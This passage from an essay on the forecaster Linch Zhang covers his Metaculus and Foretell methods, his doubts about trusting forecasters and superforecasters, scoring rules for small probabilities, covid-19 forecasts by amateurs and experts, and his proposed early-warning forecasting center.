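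Lukas Gloor drew a different lesson from winning the first Li Wenliang tournament. His method was much like Zhang's. He disliked complex models, looked for countries where a similar situation had already played out, and adjusted by intuition for the differences. But he twice lost a lot of points by being underconfident. The community prediction, which on Metaculus is a median that favours recent forecasts, was below 10%, but he felt he knew too little about the issue to go below 20%. He later concluded that he should have deferred, because being unable to agree confidently with the community is different from having a reason to disagree. He also learned that when he dropped his reason for being above the median, he should consider going slightly below it instead of only moving closer.

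For someone who wants a good score, Gloor's rule seems better, because a forecaster with no information of their own has no reason to expect to beat the median. Zhang's policy makes more sense for the crowd, and it does little harm to his own score as long as he can skip the questions he knows nothing about. The two men would disagree only about a forecaster who has some weak reason to differ from the median. Zhang believed he was less willing than most of the top 100 to update on arguments he found implausible just because others believed them, and he counted this among the reasons for his success.

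The same disagreement came up in the comments on Zhang's October post. A user called jacobpfau complained that people were copying the median, which could dilute the influence of those who knew more and make the median's reliability harder to judge. Stafforini replied that this could be reasonable if they thought the community's forecast was better than any they could make in the time they had. jacobpfau suggested that people depart from the median on about two questions for every one where they follow it. Zhang thought the best individual forecasters were on average better than Metaculus's combined forecast when they made a prediction, especially if they had spent a while on it. He was less sure once their forecasts had gone out of date.

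### The habits of Foretell's top forecasters

In November 2020, Pineda talked to some of the top 1–2% of forecasters on CSET Foretell. All of them began with the outside view, adjusted it for the specific case and then made frequent, gradual updates. A forecaster called @Odin reviewed every open forecast about once a week without waiting for news. Nuño Sempere, then first on the leaderboard, also updated about weekly, and many of his changes were smaller than five percentage points. Zhang had stopped keeping up this kind of routine by September.

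When Sempere couldn't find enough history for a base rate, he liked to use a rule named after the mathematician Laplace. In Pineda's version, an event that has not happened in the last n periods has a 1/(n+1) chance of happening in the next one. After four weeks without the event, the chance for the next week is therefore 1/5, or 20%. The textbook version is 1/(n+2), which gives 1/6, or 17%. Zhang said he could feel the difference between 17% and 20%, which here comes only from the choice of formula.

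Sempere also had two teammates. Each week they researched two questions separately, then discussed them for about an hour on Sunday, and they rarely arrived at the same probabilities. This lets people learn from each other without losing their independent estimates, which was Zhang's concern. Similarly, members of the Good Judgment Project's teams shared articles and criticised each other's reasoning, but the website did not systematically show them their teammates' predictions. Mellers and colleagues found that people randomly assigned to teams were more accurate than those who weren't. Zhang mentioned no regular team, though he often asked other amateur forecasters, and occasionally biosecurity specialists, about things that confused him.

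Pineda quotes only four forecasters, all chosen because they had done well on Foretell's first 20 questions. Lower-ranked users may have had the same habits.

### Emotional mistakes

When the question session opened on 30 June, Sempere asked Zhang whether his forecasting mistakes had a common thread. Zhang found it hard to see a true pattern but guessed that many were "emotional rather than technical." He sometimes doubled down when the evidence went against him, or updated too little out of arrogance. After those mistakes, he would update too much on minor factors. He also moved his forecasts after conversations because it seemed impolite to ignore people, even when their points hadn't persuaded him. He thought that if this diagnosis was right, looking inwards might improve his forecasts more than learning statistics or more facts.

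In the May newsletter, Sempere recommended two of Zhang's Twitter threads on forecasting mistakes. In October, Zhang linked to a thread from May on why most of his mistakes were emotional, and said he still mostly stood by it. In *David Manheim*, he shared a list of covid-19 mistakes by Manheim, a superforecaster, and hoped that effective altruists would strongly encourage people to admit mistakes in public. Manheim had replied to Zhang in July that his own calibration was off when he felt personally invested in the answer.

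Updating too little and updating too much both seem common. In simulations by Atanasov and colleagues, 65% of people would have improved their last forecasts by making larger updates, and 25% by making smaller ones. But on a separate test, forecasts on average fluctuated more than sound reasoning would justify, and only people who updated in small steps avoided this.

Zhang's diagnosis of arrogance doesn't fit his best-documented mistake, his high IFR estimate, very well. Arrogance might help explain why he dismissed much lower estimates so firmly, but scaling covid-19 deaths with deaths from all causes was a technical error. He would have needed better data on fatality by age and country to correct it.

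## How far he thinks forecasters should be trusted

In an October 2020 post, after about six months of forecasting, Zhang wrote that effective altruists, his own circle, overrate both how well forecasters predict and how much better their judgement is than other people's. He still preferred this to the attitude of wider society, where he thought almost nobody trusts generalist forecasters at all.

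In Zhang's experience, people would ask him for a prediction, he would think a bit and say something like "I dunno, 10%?", and they would treat the answer as a fully informed basis for a decision. He wanted them to treat it as one source of information among many. He wrote that in almost any situation, a reasonable person who has spent ten times as long on a question as he has should trust their own judgement much more than his. He sometimes spent only three minutes on a question, in which case half an hour would be enough.

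Zhang wrote that, to a first approximation, good forecasters are fairly smart, are willing to do the homework, and have an intuitive sense of probability. He did not include deep knowledge of the subject. These qualities help a forecaster more when the competition is weaker. In July, Zhang had explained that he didn't use his forecasting skills to invest because he assumed that everybody in finance did their homework and had a good sense of probability. Early in the pandemic, by contrast, he found predicting covid-19 shockingly uncompetitive.

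The ten-times rule uses time spent on a subject as a stand-in for knowledge, and his own fatality estimate shows the weakness of this. He had read a lot on the subject, but the Metaculus median was closer to the truth. That doesn't refute the rule, which compares one person's judgement with a single forecaster's, not a crowd's. But long study can also make someone confident in a bad method.

In the same post, Zhang also claimed that people often trust centralised data too much in novel situations, and perhaps domain experts too, though he called the latter point more debatable.

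### Superforecasters and the 1% problem

Before he took up forecasting, Zhang trusted superforecasters much more than he trusted other effective altruists. By October he considered their forecasts "just" an important part of his thinking. He saw no clear line between good forecasters and the superforecasters Good Judgment certifies, so he thought many of his doubts about good forecasters applied to superforecasters too. But the best forecasters can be much more skilled than the rest even without a clear line between them, so its absence is a better reason not to treat the certificate as decisive than to ignore it.

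In July he had called judgemental forecasting a "nascent, pre-paradigm field" and said that effective altruists overestimated how much superforecasters had figured out. Weather forecasters, intelligence analysts, insurers and epidemiologists all make predictions, and he saw no sign that there was one right way to forecast. He also thought people overestimated how much accuracy prediction markets add. He thought people could safely ignore PredictIt, a political betting site, in favour of expert models such as FiveThirtyEight's.

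His most concrete complaint was about very small probabilities. Suppose each of a set of events has a 1% chance of happening. Someone who always says 0% gets a Brier score of 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.01. Someone who correctly says 1% averages 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099. The mistake raises the average score by 0.0001, a hundredth of the increase from saying 80% when the truth is 90%. Over 50 independent questions, there is a 60% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the person saying 0% has the better score.

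The difference between a 0% and a 1% chance of catastrophe matters because a 1% chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of 10 million lives, while a 0% chance would justify no preparation.

A logarithmic score penalizes the mistake much more heavily. The table shows this score as a penalty (the negative natural logarithm, so lower is better) and adds a forecaster who says 0.01%, which is a hundred times too low.

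| Forecast when the true chance is 1% | Average Brier score | Log penalty if the event happens | Average log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.0100 | 9.21 | 0.092 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 4.61 | 0.056 |

Under the logarithmic score, a single surprise gives the person who says 0% an infinite penalty, and even the 0.01% forecaster has an average penalty 65% higher than it should be. Zhang probably didn't see this score as a complete answer, since in July he had offered to discuss why it isn't always the best measure. It can't help much with a unique catastrophe, because until the catastrophe happens, the person who said 0% has the better record under either score.

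### Crowd forecasts and existential risk

Matt Lerner, who had been forecasting for a few months, replied that Zhang's view of forecasters seemed true and was becoming the consensus on the forum. Zhang asked for examples. Lerner valued forecasting mainly as training in reasoning and as a common language for talking about the future, more than for the accuracy of its predictions. Zhang agreed and compared this to the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that imaginary cases help us discover what we believe, even if they don't tell us what is true. He added that effective altruists undervalued several niches within forecasting, even if they overrated its predictions.

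Jacob Pfau asked whether the doubts applied to crowds, particularly to Metaculus's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Pfau had become more sceptical of the site after seeing users copy the median, which Pablo Stafforini defended as sensible for people with little time. But Pfau was reassured by evidence that forecasts did not seem to get worse as the gap between a question closing and resolving grew. Zhang rated the best individuals' fresh predictions above the combined forecast, but conceded that the combined forecast usually reflected new information better.

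On AGI, the definition was a problem before anyone got to accuracy. Matthew van der Merwe quoted Metaculus's criteria, which required a single system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, at the level of a competition called the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam;
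- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play.

Van der Merwe doubted that all the forecasters had read this fine print, but Pfau suspected that most were used to checking it. Zhang agreed that the criteria differed greatly from what effective altruists usually mean by AGI. He had no strong opinion on whether a random AI safety researcher would predict better than Metaculus when a system would meet those criteria.

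He was "pretty suspicious" of forecasts of existential risks such as human extinction, including those in Metaculus's Ragnarok series. He didn't think specialists should strongly defer to these forecasts, though he suspected that most would benefit from reading them and the comments. His suspicion seems justified. The probabilities are often small and the time horizons long, so a good record on next month's covid-19 cases is weak evidence that someone can estimate them.

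Later evidence also supports his refusal to treat superforecasters as clearly superior. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 superforecasters and domain experts who made forecasts between June and October 2022. The two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so the results give no reason to prefer the experts either.

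### Amateurs and epidemiologists in spring 2020

The first months of covid-19 allow a more direct test, because amateurs and specialists were predicting similar numbers and the answers came within weeks. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports on 13 surveys of infectious-disease modellers between February and May 2020. McAndrew and Reich averaged the experts' probabilities, with equal weights, into a single forecast.

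In the fifth survey, on 16 and 17 March, the experts' forecasts were too low. According to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, the 18 experts' combined forecast gave an 80% chance that the United States would have reported between 7,061 and 24,180 cases by 22 March. The count was 33,404. For 29 March, their 80% interval was 10,500 to 81,500, and the count was 139,061.

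Metaculus users did badly on case growth too. One recalled that the site's median on a similar question at about the same date was too low by a factor of about six. He thought the main surprise was how fast New York expanded its testing. Confirmed cases depend on testing as well as on infections, so it was hard to judge anyone's understanding of the virus from this question.

Once the surveys and Metaculus asked the same questions, informal comparisons on the Effective Altruism Forum gave mixed results. One commenter first found the experts somewhat ahead, then added that Metaculus had overtaken them as more data came in. Another said that by late April and May, amateurs on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open were generally beating the surveys on one-week forecasts. This commenter concluded that the amateurs had a better idea of how many people were already infected, or of how testing and reporting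 would change. Being better at predicting politics would not explain the result, the commenter argued, because people take days to develop symptoms, get tested and receive a result, so a new government measure can hardly affect the case count within a week.

Zhang complained about the question with a 4 pm Sunday deadline in the tenth survey of this series. Scoring it against the complete figures would make Metaculus users who had allowed for the late data look worse than experts who had answered the question in the intended sense. His objection was fair, though it helped his own side. A few questions like this can easily change the result of a comparison over a dozen or so surveys.

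Peer-reviewed work supports crowd forecasts in general. Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022) found in *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* that combined human forecasts were accurate and often beat computational models. Some of the team worked for Metaculus or Good Judgment, so they had an interest in the result. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* compared self-declared experts with non-experts on forecasts two weeks ahead. Each group did worse than the two combined. When forecasting cases, the experts' error was about 6% higher than the whole crowd's. The groups were small, typically eight experts and 11 non-experts, and a bigger group has an advantage because more individual errors cancel out.

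On short-range covid-19 questions, a crowd of keen amateurs forecast about as well as a panel of specialists, and sometimes better. Zhang's complaint still holds, because he mainly objected to how much weight people gave one forecaster's quick guess.

### Why he called accuracy overrated

In the July session JP Addison asked Zhang why pure accuracy is overrated. He answered that forecasting in the usual sense is one of about six stages. They are easier to follow with an example, so suppose a hospital is planning its staffing for the winter:

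1. **Noticing the uncertainty.** The managers realise that their plan assumes a mild winter, and that they could put a number on this.
2. **Collecting data.** Someone gathers past admissions and current infection figures.
3. **Question operationalization.** The vague worry becomes "How many covid-19 patients will be in the hospital on 15 January?"
4. **Forecasting.** People give probabilities for the possible answers.
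5. **Making the forecast useful.** The forecasters explain the result to the managers, and go back and change the question if it doesn't help with staffing.
6. **Evaluation.** In January, someone checks the forecasts against the count.

Leaderboards measure only the fourth stage, where Zhang did most of his forecasting work. He thought much of the value came from the first stage, because people often don't recognise their assumptions as assumptions. Even at the fourth stage, he thought other qualities could matter more than further accuracy once forecasts were accurate enough. A forecaster who spends weeks perfecting one answer has less time for other questions, and a client may learn little from a bare number. For example, he considered stock market prices extremely accurate in a sense, but it takes a lot of work to infer from them how worried to be about a recession or a famine.

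Zhang told William Kiely that skill at operationalizing questions was scarcer than skill at answering them. David Manheim explained why operationalizing is hard: a question should capture what people want to know and also have a clear answer, and these aims often conflict. Total infections matter more than confirmed cases but are much harder to count. Forecasting excess deaths avoids some of the problems with testing, but it also requires thinking about car accidents and influenza. Mark Xu worried that by the time a question was specific enough to forecast, it had lost most of what he cared about.

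Kiely also asked whether forecasting was a good use of time for people in the top 1% or 5%. Zhang thought that was plausible, but he saw more forecasting talent than people willing and able to use it. He didn't know why, given that a more precise sense of uncertainty seemed useful almost everywhere. One explanation, suggested by his own six stages, is that another good forecaster adds little if nobody is writing useful questions or acting on the answers.

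### The early-warning forecasting center

In March 2022, while at Rethink Priorities, he proposed an organisation that would handle the whole forecasting process. In *Early-warning Forecasting Center*, Zhang (2022) compared it to a hedge fund, but one that would turn large amounts of information into probabilities instead of prices. The center would share these privately with decision-makers in effective altruism. It would eventually employ 50 to 1,000 people, mostly non-forecasters who would build data pipelines, follow the news, write precise questions and talk to the people using the forecasts.

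The forecasting side would have three kinds of team. Every three to 12 months, "cold teams" would work through all the questions, such as the chance of an extremely deadly pandemic in the coming year. "Signal teams" would watch for changes, such as unusual numbers of pneumonia cases in one city. "Hot teams" would then update the estimates, ideally within 24 hours. If the probability passed a preset threshold, the center would alert a trusted organization such as the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He tentatively defined the pandemic to watch for as an incurable disease that kills everyone it infects, has already infected more than 1,000 people, and spreads from each case to more than four others on average in a population without immunity.

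The proposal also let Zhang avoid a question he had never answered. In 2020 Stephen Clare had asked whether forecasting was feasible on the timescales relevant to existential risk. Zhang wanted to think it through properly, and in August he still intended to reply. Another user, MichaelA, pointed to a review by Luke Muehlhauser, who had tried to check forecasts made ten or more years ahead and learned little, because many were too vague to score and few included probabilities.

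Two years later Zhang still didn't know whether people could forecast well that far ahead. He argued that short-range forecasts, from about a week to three years, could reduce long-term risks anyway, because even a disaster with permanent effects is at some point only weeks away. If covid-19 had killed everyone it infected, he wrote, two or three weeks' notice could have been dramatically useful, because specialists could have dropped everything to work on it and others could have isolated themselves or warned contacts in government.

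He acknowledged that his case for AI was weaker. Nobody yet knew which warning signs to ask about. He hoped researchers would be much less confused within ten years, and he wanted trained forecasters to be ready by then.

He preferred a private firm to a public prediction market, partly because he thought markets were a poor way to organise small numbers of forecasters, perhaps fewer than 1,000. He noted that very few companies organise themselves internally as markets. He also expected large prediction markets to waste a lot of effort duplicating work, and thought some forecasts might contain dangerous information. He considered housing the center in the US government, but thought the loss of control probably outweighed the extra influence. However, secrecy would stop outsiders from checking the center's record, a drawback he didn't dwell on even though he had spent 2020 warning people not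 to take forecasters on trust.

The main objection in the comments was that Zhang had described the center without showing that it would be useful. The critic wanted more examples of questions, of actions that early warning would make possible, and of how much those actions would be worth. Zhang agreed that the title implied a broader argument than the post made, and he later changed the title. He also paid Sage, a forecasting consultancy, to turn the post's main points of disagreement into forecastable questions. When someone asked how that had gone, he said that Sage had written some questions but he had never got round to reviewing them.

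False alarms would be another difficulty. If the center were well calibrated and sent an alert whenever its estimate reached 10%, about nine in ten alerts would be false, and the people receiving them might stop responding. The center would also have to tell very small probabilities apart, and Zhang had found forecasters' records least informative in that range.

A warning also doesn't guarantee action. Zhang wrote that many effective altruists had seen covid-19 coming, and some had bought masks and food, but very few had done much to limit the crisis in its earliest days. He therefore suggested pairing the center with a crisis response unit. A 2024 funding memo for Sentinel, a project that combines forecasting with emergency response, links to his post, though the link doesn't show how much he influenced the project.

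### His more recent views

Zhang is a visiting scholar at Forethought. His biography there lists a fund manager role, but this may be out of date, since his newsletter's biography on Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists "grantmaker" among his past jobs.

In August 2025, Linch briefly assessed forecasting again in *Which Ways of Knowing Actually Work?* (Linch, 2025), which ranked methods of finding the truth by efficiency, reliability and track record. Reading came top and arguing on Twitter came last. He put forecasting and prediction markets in the C tier, alongside expert intuition and historical analysis, because they showed promise but had "a very limited track record to date". He added in a footnote that their costs and benefits had both been very low so far. He considered the ranking tentative, but thought forecasting and prediction markets were more likely to fall than to rise.

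This is consistent with his doubts in 2020, though he doesn't appear to have revisited those arguments in detail. In *Surprising but Inevitable*, Linch (2026) looked back on the newsletter's first 21 posts, none of them mainly about forecasting. He was drafting a post on why people shouldn't read writers just because those writers are smarter than them, partly because he questioned how well intelligence predicts accuracy among the writers people are likely to read.

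In a forum comment included in *All of Linch's Comments + Replies*, Zhang also discussed track records in predicting growth that looks exponential but will eventually level off. He wrote that someone who keeps predicting that the trend will continue will be wrong exactly once, while someone who keeps predicting that it is about to break will be right exactly once. The first person will have a much better record, but Zhang thought it very valuable to work out when the turning point would come.
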